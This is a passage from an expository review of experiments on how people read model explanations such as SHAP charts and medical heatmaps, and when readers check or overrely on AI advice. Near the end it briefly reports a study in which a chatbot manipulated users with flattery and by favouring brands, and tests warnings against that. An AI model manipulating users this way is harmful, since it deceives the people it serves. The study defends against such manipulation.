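On average, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, and both experience and accurate reading were associated with lower deployment ratings. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, and some of the relationships are weaker than their wording suggests. For instance, they describe the correlation of −0.17 between experience and confidence in the explanations as strong.

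*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among non-experts, who used SHAP and four other tools to examine biased models. The better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, largely because they were more likely to notice the bias. Lower trust in a faulty model can therefore be a sign that an explanation is working.

Everyone in the 2020 project had charts, so the project can't show whether the charts did any harm. The same people might have missed even more faults without them.

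### With charts and without

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added the missing comparison. They recruited 119 people who worked with machine learning and gave each a code notebook with the income data and a trained model. The data again had the false ages and the two education columns. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and assigned each person to one of five groups.

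Two groups had static charts, from either a GAM or SHAP. Two others had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, built on the same kinds of model. These tools let a user change a person's age or education and see how the prediction changes, or look for a small change that would reverse the prediction. The control group had an ordinary model with no ready-made explanations. It received code for ranking the inputs, the raw numbers behind a one-input plot, and a link to a package for explaining single predictions, but participants had to write any further code themselves.

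Kaur and colleagues based their predictions on bounded rationality, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. People have limited information and mental capacity, so they can't compare every option before choosing. Instead they often satisfice, stopping at the first option that seems good enough. Someone ordering dinner through an app may pick a highly rated dish without reading the whole menu, and will usually get a good meal. Satisficing goes wrong when an option can seem good enough and still be wrong, as when a data scientist accepts an explanation because it sounds sensible.

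Bounded rationality is compatible with Kahneman's dual-process theory, but it describes when people stop thinking rather than how they think. A person can satisfice after an hour of careful work if the result then seems good enough. Kaur and colleagues measured satisficing mainly by time and effort, and expected people with static charts to spend little of either.

Kaur and colleagues expected more from the interactive tools. Earlier researchers had argued that interaction keeps people engaged and promotes deliberate thinking. With a static chart, someone else has already chosen the question, but a person who changes an age from 38 to 39 in an interactive tool has to think of one first. The tools also save people from writing code. Kaur and colleagues therefore predicted that people with interactive tools would spend more time but less effort than the control group, and answer more accurately.

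Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, and could click for a hint on any of them. One question showed the inputs for a person and asked what the model had predicted and why. The correct answer was that it had predicted a high income because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One wrong answer was that the intercept had caused a low prediction, which was tempting because the intercept had a conspicuous negative bar. Another tempting wrong answer was that the person had never married, which fits a common belief about income.

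| Average | Control | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

As predicted, people who had static charts spent about a fifth to a quarter as much time as the control group, reported less effort and got fewer answers right. They also found the charts easy to use, and some said the charts matched common sense.

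The predictions about interactive tools failed. People with those tools were as quick as people with static charts and no more accurate, but reported much more effort. One described the What-If Tool as "extremely burdensome to navigate", and a user of the dashboard complained of needing too many clicks for one small change. Much of the effort apparently went into operating the tools. Kaur and colleagues call this "surviving", and suggest that people fell back on rules of thumb out of frustration.

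That is close to Karolczak and Stefanowski's view that overloaded readers revert to quick judgement. It also shows a weakness in the bounded-rationality account. If people satisfice both when a tool is easy, because they feel they have understood, and when it is hard, because they are frustrated, the theory can explain poor answers with almost any tool. It can make predictions only if it specifies how much effort is the right amount. Kaur and colleagues point to the control group, which worked fairly hard without becoming frustrated, but they identified that level of effort after seeing the results.

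Two crowded dashboards are also a narrow test of interactivity. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people who could interact with explanations of how different inputs would change the output felt substantially more trust and understanding than people with static explanations. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because people can feel more trust and understanding without being more accurate. Across all five groups in the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25). However, the control group alone could have produced much of this correlation, since it was both more accurate and less confident than the other groups.

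### How much the 2024 experiment shows

The four groups with tools did little better than guessing. They scored between 41 and 44 per cent, while a person who picked at random would score 40 per cent on average, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

The published counts and scores also show which kinds of answer people chose:

| Type of answer | Expected from guessing | Four tool groups | Control |
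|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Correct and easy to reach by a rule of thumb | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| Wrong but tempting | 40% | 43% | 35% |
| Wrong and not tempting | 20% | 15% | 6% |

People with tools chose the tempting wrong options barely more often than chance. If they had been stopping at the first plausible answer, they should have chosen those options much more often. The control group's mistakes fit that explanation better, since 44 of its 51 wrong answers were tempting ones. The tool groups look more like a mixture of people who worked out some answers and people who guessed.

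So many participants may have guessed because they found the tools baffling, or because they didn't much care, as they received a flat $25 however well they did. Paying for accuracy might have changed the result, as we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Kaur and colleagues recruited through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and removed seven people for spam-like text, but this check could miss an uninterested participant who wrote one sensible sentence and clicked at random.

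Random assignment should spread uninterested people evenly across the groups, unless more of them drop out of some groups than others. The control task was the hardest, and Kaur and colleagues added hints to it because they feared that people would drop out. If uninterested people did leave that group more often, those who stayed would have been unusually willing to work. The final groups were similar in size, but that doesn't rule this out, because they may have started with different numbers of people.

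The difference in time is also less striking than it looks. People in the control group spent a good deal of their 20 minutes reading documentation and finding, writing or repairing code, rather than doubting the model. The tools did this work for everyone else. Times in the control group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes, so a few very slow people may have raised the average.

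That work may still have been what helped, because drawing a plot requires a person to decide what to plot and look at the numbers that go into it. If so, the lesson is that making a chart teaches people more than receiving one, which is a weaker claim than saying that charts impair understanding. The control group could also see some of the same material, since its hint for the prediction question contained the single-prediction chart. A fairer test would add a group that receives the finished code and only has to run it.

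The size of the effect is also uncertain because the groups were small. The control group got about three questions out of five right, and the others about two. For GAM charts, the difference was 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25. The analysis of answer types seems more precise than it is, because it treats 595 answers as independent when they came from 119 people. It also reports a large effect of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that figure comes from dividing by the number of people. The test counted answers, and dividing by the number of answers gives 0.21.

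The control group probably learned more than the other four groups, since it did better than all of them and scored well above chance. The evidence that satisficing explains the difference is much weaker.

### Experts and novices

The 2020 and 2024 projects had different findings about experience. In the 2020 survey, experienced people read the charts better and were more cautious about deployment. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not predict who would satisfice, although people with more hours of using such tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that a chart made tempting.

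In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied how experience changes the way people work. They watched 12 experts and 11 novices explore data on *Titanic* passengers, using SHAP charts of a model that predicted who survived. Participants thought aloud during the task, then answered ten multiple-choice questions and talked about how they had used the charts. Sessions lasted a little over an hour.

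Naqvi and colleagues had difficulty finding real data scientists. Their first call for participants, on public forums and LinkedIn, drew 400 people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, most of them turned out to know much less than their scores implied, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and personal contacts. Online surveys of data scientists could have the same problem without anyone noticing, because nobody talks to the participants.

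The experts began with the data. They asked what it was for, formed hypotheses and used SHAP as one of several ways to check them. They typically studied one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. Many distrusted SHAP because they could not see how it calculated its values, and some wrote their own code instead. This distrust also led several experts to blame SHAP for odd results that came from the data or the model, which gave them a reason to ignore charts that showed real problems. Only two correctly traced such problems to the data or the model.

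The novices turned to the charts quickly and kept using them. They spent longer on the tutorial, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the charts before answering questions. One kept returning to them because some results were surprising. But novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the data. The chart led one to explain that first-class passengers survived more often because they were probably in a more secure part of the ship with more boats, but it could not show whether that was the reason.

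Novices preferred simple bar charts and found the denser plots cluttered or confusing. Experts preferred the dense plots, which let them compare cases and draw their own conclusions, and some suspected that the bar charts were too simple. A chart that novices accept quickly may therefore make experts wary.

Novices scored 81 per cent on the questions and experts 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The questions also favoured the novices, because many tested how well people could read the SHAP charts, which the novices had studied more closely. They were a weaker test of who would have stopped a faulty model from going into use.

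The line between novices and experts is also not very firm. Naqvi and colleagues set the threshold for an expert at 67 per cent on the knowledge test, then moved people to the other group if their interviews did not match their scores. They describe such cases as rare, but seven of the 11 novices had scored above the threshold and one of the 12 experts had scored below it. All the participants were between 21 and 30, and two of the experts had been in their jobs for only five months. The study therefore compares younger data scientists who seemed more practised to their interviewers with others who seemed less practised.

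By contrast, *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), a survey of software developers, found that the less experienced developers were unsure or sceptical that SHAP or a similar tool, LIME, would help them find faults, while half of the experienced ones saw at least some benefit. Novices may doubt a tool when surveyed about it in general but still rely on it when they have no other guide.

The high scores in both of Naqvi and colleagues' groups are perhaps more informative than the gap between them. People with SHAP charts got 42 per cent right in the 2024 experiment and about 77 per cent in this study. The questions were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But these participants spent about 20 minutes exploring the charts, on video, while a researcher prompted them to explain their thinking. Novices who at first misread the more complicated plots read them more accurately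 by the end. Evidently, even people who first take SHAP at face value can learn to read it when they have time and someone to explain their thinking to.

Naqvi and colleagues suggest having experts and novices record separately what they see in a chart before they compare notes. An expert's distrust of the tool would then not cut short a novice's exploration, and the expert could still question the novice's conclusions. Everyone in the study worked alone, so the researchers could not observe whether such a team would find more faults.

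## How people read heatmaps laid over images

The inputs in a feature-importance chart have names, so someone who sees a long bar for age at least knows which input it refers to. The inputs to an image model are pixels, which have no names. A heatmap colours the picture itself, and the reader has to work out what in the coloured area mattered.

### From a picture to a heatmap

An image classifier computes a score for every possible label and picks the highest-scoring one. The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, which is how sensitive a label's score is to a small change in each pixel. If a picture had only two pixels and the score were $3x_1 - 2x_2$, the gradient would be $(3, -2)$. Brightening the first pixel by one unit would raise the score by 3, and brightening the second would lower it by 2. On real photographs, the plain gradient tends to look like noise.

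Grad-CAM, a common alternative, works with larger areas. Many image models pass a picture through a series of layers that turn it into a stack of small grids, or feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the last of these stacks and computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

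where $S$ is the label's score, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average effect on the score of a little more of pattern $k$. The last step replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose a photo shows a husky on grass, and the model has two feature maps with four cells each, one for pointed ears and one for grass. (Real feature maps rarely match such tidy patterns.) If slightly increasing the value in each cell of the ears map would raise the husky score by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 per unit, the weight for ears is the average of these four numbers, 0.5. Suppose also that the weight for grass is −0.1, and that for the label "wolf" the weights are 0.4 for ears and −0.2 for grass.

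| Part of the photo | Ears | Grass | Heat for "husky" | Heat for "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | 0 (from −0.4) | 0 (from −0.8) |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 0 (from −0.4) | 0 (from −0.8) |

Software usually stretches the grid over the photo and rescales the colours so that the hottest cell is the brightest. The top right cell then has 27 per cent of full heat for "husky" and 17 per cent for "wolf", and the two heatmaps are otherwise identical. Someone who is given the wrong answer, "wolf", therefore sees a bright patch on the animal's head, which looks like a good reason to call it a wolf. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, since both scores depend on the ears.

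The heatmap also doesn't show why the patch mattered. In a real photo, the same patch would contain ears, eyes and fur, and the colour doesn't distinguish between them. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proposes sketches instead, partly because heatmap users may know where to look but not why that region is relevant. Grad-CAM also hides evidence against a label. The grass lowered both scores, but it has no colour, like an area that made no difference.

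### Scrambling the model

A heatmap is faithful if it highlights the parts of the image that influenced the model's output. This is hard to judge by eye because we usually don't know in advance which parts those were.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple way to catch heatmap methods that ignore the model. Everything a network has learned is in its weights. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognize anything, so a heatmap that explains the network should change a great deal.

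They tried this on Inception v3, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. They scrambled its weights block by block, from the output back to the input. They also scrambled smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together.

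Adebayo and colleagues also trained new networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95 per cent of the random labels but could only guess the labels of new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, although the network had learned nothing about what makes a zero. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests.

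Some methods gave results that were harder to interpret. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape appears even if the gradient is random. When Inception v3 was scrambled, the pattern of positive and negative values in these maps soon lost any relation to the original. But the outline of the bird in the photo was still visible, and a person could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

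For comparison, the researchers ran an edge detector, a standard tool that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps, and it could also highlight the parts of a picture that seemed relevant to the label. A heatmap that highlights the right object is therefore no evidence that the model used that object.

Later researchers mostly accepted this lesson but questioned what the test shows about particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a digit is the only thing in its picture, so trained and random networks may both respond to it. They made harder pictures by joining two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group. Guided Backprop then highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photos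 for a random one, so its output evidently does depend on the model when a picture contains more than one object.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a useless method can pass. One of the measures used in 2018 to compare heatmaps contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. Two maps of random dots have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor small, and the test counts this as a large change. A method that drew random dots would get an excellent score.

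Binder's team also argues that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the later layers are random. If the earlier layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so the lake should stay blank. In another test, they blurred parts of the image, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and measured how far the model's score fell. Guided Backprop did much better than the plain gradient on this test but worse on the scrambling test. Binder and colleagues conclude that scrambling is not an adequate way to rank methods.

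Researchers still use it as a basic check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone publishing such explanations report at least one of the 2018 tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a method whose maps kept almost exactly the same pixel ranking after random numbers replaced the weights in three of the network's last layers. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that SplitLRP ignores the model.

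Tests that cover up parts of the image have problems too. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a model that sorted breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They removed patches in the order each heatmap ranked them and averaged the model's remaining confidence, so a lower score is better. When they blocked the model from attending to the patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.34 and a random order scored 0.51. When they painted the patches black instead, the scores were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.36. Black squares look so unlike a normal scan that they probably disrupt the model's predictions wherever they are.

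Most of the methods that explain a specific label highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their scores differed widely. Grad-CAM was one of the two most faithful methods, although its map of one malignant case was more diffuse than the others. A doctor who chose the neatest map of that case would have passed it over. The ranking may not carry over to better models, because this model was right on only 57 per cent of test scans.

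A doctor with a single heatmap can't run any of these tests. They can judge whether the map looks sensible, and Kahneman's theory predicts that they will do this instead of answering the harder question of whether it is faithful to the model. This can mislead them because an unfaithful heatmap may look sensible. But a faithful heatmap of a bad model should look wrong, so a quick glance might be enough to reveal the problem.

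### Heatmaps that should have been a warning

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether it is enough. Their participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

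Participants had no AI advice on the first two cases, which measured how well they did alone. They saw a model's assessment for the next six and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last. Three of the six AI cases used a reasonably accurate model and three used a deliberately biased one, according to Miliard, in *JAMA research*. Participants were randomly assigned to see the AI's assessments with a heatmap (226 people) or without one (231).

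One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such maps obviously wrong and expected participants to stop relying on the model, but that this was "surprisingly not the case".

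| Change from 73% accuracy without AI | Assessment alone | Assessment and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmap recovered about 2 points of the loss, but Healthcare Dive reported that this improvement was not statistically significant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from participants diagnosing conditions patients did not have.

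Accuracy fell about as much without the heatmaps, so they did not cause the overreliance here, but they did not prevent it either. Fast thinking is one possible reason, because a participant who had already accepted the diagnosis might hardly look at the map. Those who did look may not have known how to interpret it. A clinician cannot tell from colour over a bone that the model is reacting to age, and someone unfamiliar with heatmaps might assume that the model had used the lungs as well. Jabbour made a similar point to Malcom and Smith, saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

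Lack of information is a weaker excuse in this study than in most, because a clinician can tell that bone is a strange place to look for pneumonia without knowing why the model used it. However, accuracy figures can't show which participants ignored the heatmap and which misread it. Asking them afterwards what the coloured area meant would have helped.

### Quicker agreement with a box

Another experiment did measure time. Between April and September 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI called ChestAId. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two. Participants looked at each X-ray before they saw the advice, then accepted, changed or rejected it.

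Some physicians saw a heatmap-like box around the region that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. This is a local explanation because it concerns one image. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's own, as a global explanation of how the AI compares images with examples. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples, so the study did not test whether the explanations were faithful to a real model.

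| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes made physicians faster, and more accurate when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The researchers also combined agreement and speed into a measure of "simple trust", which was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. For wrong advice, most of that difference probably reflects speed, since the two groups made about the same number of mistakes.

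This looks more like fast acceptance than the Michigan result does. Physicians spent hardly any longer on wrong advice than on right advice, although the wrong advice led most of them to a wrong diagnosis. But a box also speeds up checking by showing the reader where to look. This helps with a rib fracture, which is easy to miss among two dozen ribs but much easier to confirm once it has been pointed out. When the AI correctly suggested one, 64 per cent of physicians with a box got the diagnosis right, against 46 per cent of those with a typical example. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes increased overreliance or the typical examples slowed people down.

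Heatmaps may be most useful when the reader can recognize the problem on sight. They show where to look, which can't settle a diagnosis when the dispute is over what the highlighted tissue means. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that heatmaps improved experts' performance on visual inspection tasks. By contrast, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans and gained almost nothing from heatmaps. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heatmap as well, and the last increase was not statistically significant.

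### What readers look at

Eye-tracking shows more directly whether people check. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged whether 16 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, then again with highlighted regions and text naming the suspicious features. Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. Some of that gain could have come from seeing each lesion twice.

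The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI, so they did not simply accept whatever it suggested. More stops can mean more careful checking, but they can also mean confusion or trouble finding the feature the AI refers to.

People can also respond very differently to the same display. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) reports on three radiologists who read chest X-rays with software that marks possible abnormalities. Two agreed with the software in 8 per cent of the cases where it marked something falsely, and the third did so in 67 per cent. In 12 cases where the software missed an abnormality, the third radiologist was right twice with the software and eight times without it. All three saw the same marks, so a lack of information can't explain why the third relied on them much more. Three people are too few to show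 how common such readers are.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested checking most directly, in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and a sign to look for there, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card had no heatmap and did not repeat the diagnosis.

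When the advice was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer looking at the X-ray. This suggests that clinicians will check when they know what to check for, which fits the idea that ordinary heatmaps contain too little information. However, Han and colleagues did not compare the card with a heatmap, so people might have looked back at the X-ray just as often with a heatmap.

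## What makes a reader stop and check

Han and colleagues used a card to tell clinicians which sign to look for, but most charts come without such a prompt, so readers need some other reason to check. Researchers have offered three accounts of when readers check. In one, people think slowly because they doubt their first answer. In another, they weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. In the newest, people who see an AI's answer may not form their own, so they have no first answer to doubt.

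### Doubt about a first answer

In *Instinct vs Reason*, the psychologist Valerie Thompson divides an intuition into the answer that comes to mind and a judgement of how right it feels, which she calls the feeling of rightness. People go with the answer when this feeling is strong and are more likely to think again when it is weak. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) suggests that a biased answer can feel right simply because it came easily.

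This leaves open what makes an answer feel wrong. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the traditional explanation is circular. Suppose you can win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one red, and the large tray holds 100, nine red. The small tray gives the better chance (10 per cent against 9), but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. In the traditional account, fast thinking compares the numbers of red marbles, only slow thinking can compare the proportions, and slow thinking starts when the two comparisons disagree. But noticing the disagreement requires comparing the proportions first, so slow thinking would have to be running already in order to start.

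De Neys's solution is to drop the assumption that proportions are beyond fast thinking. Adults have practised fractions since childhood, so both answers can come to mind without effort. People then deliberate if the two intuitions are about equally strong. He suggests this measure of their uncertainty:

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

Here $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1. Deliberation starts when $U$ rises above a threshold and stops when $U$ falls back below it. Deliberation changes the strengths, for instance by suppressing one intuition.

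For example, suppose a reader of the plot with the false spike at age 38 has an intuition of strength 0.9 that the plot is reasonable, and another of strength 0.2 that a one-year jump is odd (these numbers are invented). $U$ is then 0.3, which is below a threshold of 0.6, so the reader moves on. If the plot also showed that twice as many people were 38 as 37 or 39, the second intuition might rise to 0.7. $U$ would then be 0.8, and the reader would stop to think.

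Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people answer each problem twice. They first give whatever answer comes to mind, usually under time pressure or while memorizing something else (Bago and De Neys, 2017, imposed both constraints). Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like. People who ended up right were often right from the start, whereas most would have started out wrong if correct answers required slow thinking. People who get such problems wrong also tend to show some sensitivity to the conflict. They take longer and feel less sure than they do on versions without a conflict, such as one where the large tray has 11 red marbles and really is the better choice.

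Deliberation still helps a little. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which obstructing deliberation lowered accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems from 62 to 52 per cent. If the same is true of charts, making readers think for longer will help less than Kahneman's theory implies, and giving them a competing intuition may be more useful. Experience could also supply that intuition. A data scientist who has often seen people fill in missing values with an average may immediately notice that a spike at the average age is odd.

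De Neys's article drew 34 published replies. Dewey objects that De Neys attacks too strong a version of the traditional theory, and would rather ask which judgements people are likely to reach by intuition and which by deliberation. De Neys answers that he claims only that fast thinking can produce the answers thought to require slow thinking, not that it always will. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, argues that experiments on how one mental process interferes with another reveal little about how the second process works on its own.

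In their reply to De Neys's article, Tinghög, Koppel and Västfjäll agree with his criticism but consider it less important than he does. They value dual-process theory as a general framework and say it became influential because it is practically impossible to falsify. Such a framework is little help to a designer who wants to know whether a particular chart will make people check. De Neys has a similar problem, since he concedes that no experiment can rule out a moment of deliberation before the first answer. The theory also doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as slow.

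De Neys's formula also doesn't describe some chart readers well. If a problem prompts no intuition, both strengths are zero, $U$ is 1 and the person should deliberate. But in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, many people given baffling tools seem to have guessed instead. De Neys says he has not yet included the effort of thinking in his model.

A warning from outside can change what readers do even if they feel no doubt. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without warnings, people followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. When a separate program warned them at the moment of manipulation, they followed 53.7 per cent. But the warnings did not make people better at recognizing the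 manipulation, and 80 per cent of all participants never flagged any. The warnings may just have made people warier in general. It would also be hard to warn readers about a faulty model in this way, because a program that could reliably detect the fault would let developers fix it before anyone had to read a chart.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) start from effort, which De Neys leaves out. They argue that people choose, perhaps unconsciously, between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by doing it alone or by verifying the AI's answer. On this view, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because they saved people too little work. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate ingredient by ingredient takes about as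 much work as estimating the whole meal yourself.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to vary the amount of work. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 per cent of the time, close to people's 83.5 per cent accuracy in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall. Participants first practised with feedback and then worked without it. The five studies included 731 people, and the researchers used some of their data more than once.

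| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze, and whether people saw the highlighted route | The route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340 (170 from study 1) | Highlighted route or the same route in words | Less overreliance with the highlighted route |
| 3 | 286 (255 from studies 1 and 2) | How obvious the explanation made a mistake | No overreliance with the most obvious version |
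| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents for each correct answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay for mazes with and without an explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations that saved more effort |

The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they overrelied on it more in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in the medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help there too. The written version ("left, up, right, up") forced people to trace the route themselves and was no better than no explanation.

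In the most obvious version in study 3, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong answers each, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. In study 5, people gave up about 19 more credits out of 100, worth about 2 cents, for a highlighted route than for a written one.

The effect of the bonus is the best evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, because the bonus changed nothing about the maze or the explanation. But each person worked for both bonuses, which may have made the difference more noticeable than it would be in an ordinary job. Fast thinking alone could account for the results for highlighted routes, since a line that changes colour at a wall reveals the mistake at a glance, and people may reject the answer without deciding to check. The benefit of explanations in the hardest mazes did not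 clearly depend on Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the choice in words, but a simple version is easy to write as a formula. A person checks the AI's answer when

$$p \times q \times V > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $q$ is the chance that checking would catch the mistake, $V$ is the value of catching it, and $C$ is the cost of the effort.

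Suppose a lender loses $500 in profit on each application it wrongly refuses, and a loan officer's time costs $1 a minute. In one case, the AI recommends refusal because the income on the form doesn't match the payslip, and it highlights both figures. The officer can compare them in half a minute. In another case, the AI predicts that the applicant will default and shows a SHAP chart of the facts that raised the predicted risk. The officer could study the chart and the file for ten minutes and still have little idea whether the applicant would repay.

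| Illustrative case | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Value of catching it | Expected gain | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip with both figures highlighted | 5% | 90% | $500 | $22.50 | $0.50 |
| Default prediction with a SHAP chart | 5% | 10% | $500 | $2.50 | $10 |

Checking the payslip is worthwhile, but studying the SHAP chart to check the prediction is not. The full ten minutes of study would cost the lender $10 and save an average of $2.50. Neither halving the study time nor doubling the value of a caught mistake would change this. Raising the chance of catching the mistake to 50 per cent would, because the expected gain would then be $12.50. The formula also leaves out the risk that an officer who checks will overrule good advice. Including that risk would make studying the chart even less worthwhile.

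### What a reader can verify

Most model explanations may give people little chance of catching a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. It compares a maze to computer science problems whose solutions are very hard to find but quick to check.

An explanation's format matters less than what it lets people verify. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer immediately. The highlights in the reviews Bansal and colleagues used didn't allow this, because the reader still had to read the rest of the review. A small change to the task can also make an explanation insufficient for checking the answer. A highlighted route proves that an exit is reachable, but it doesn't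 show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each one.

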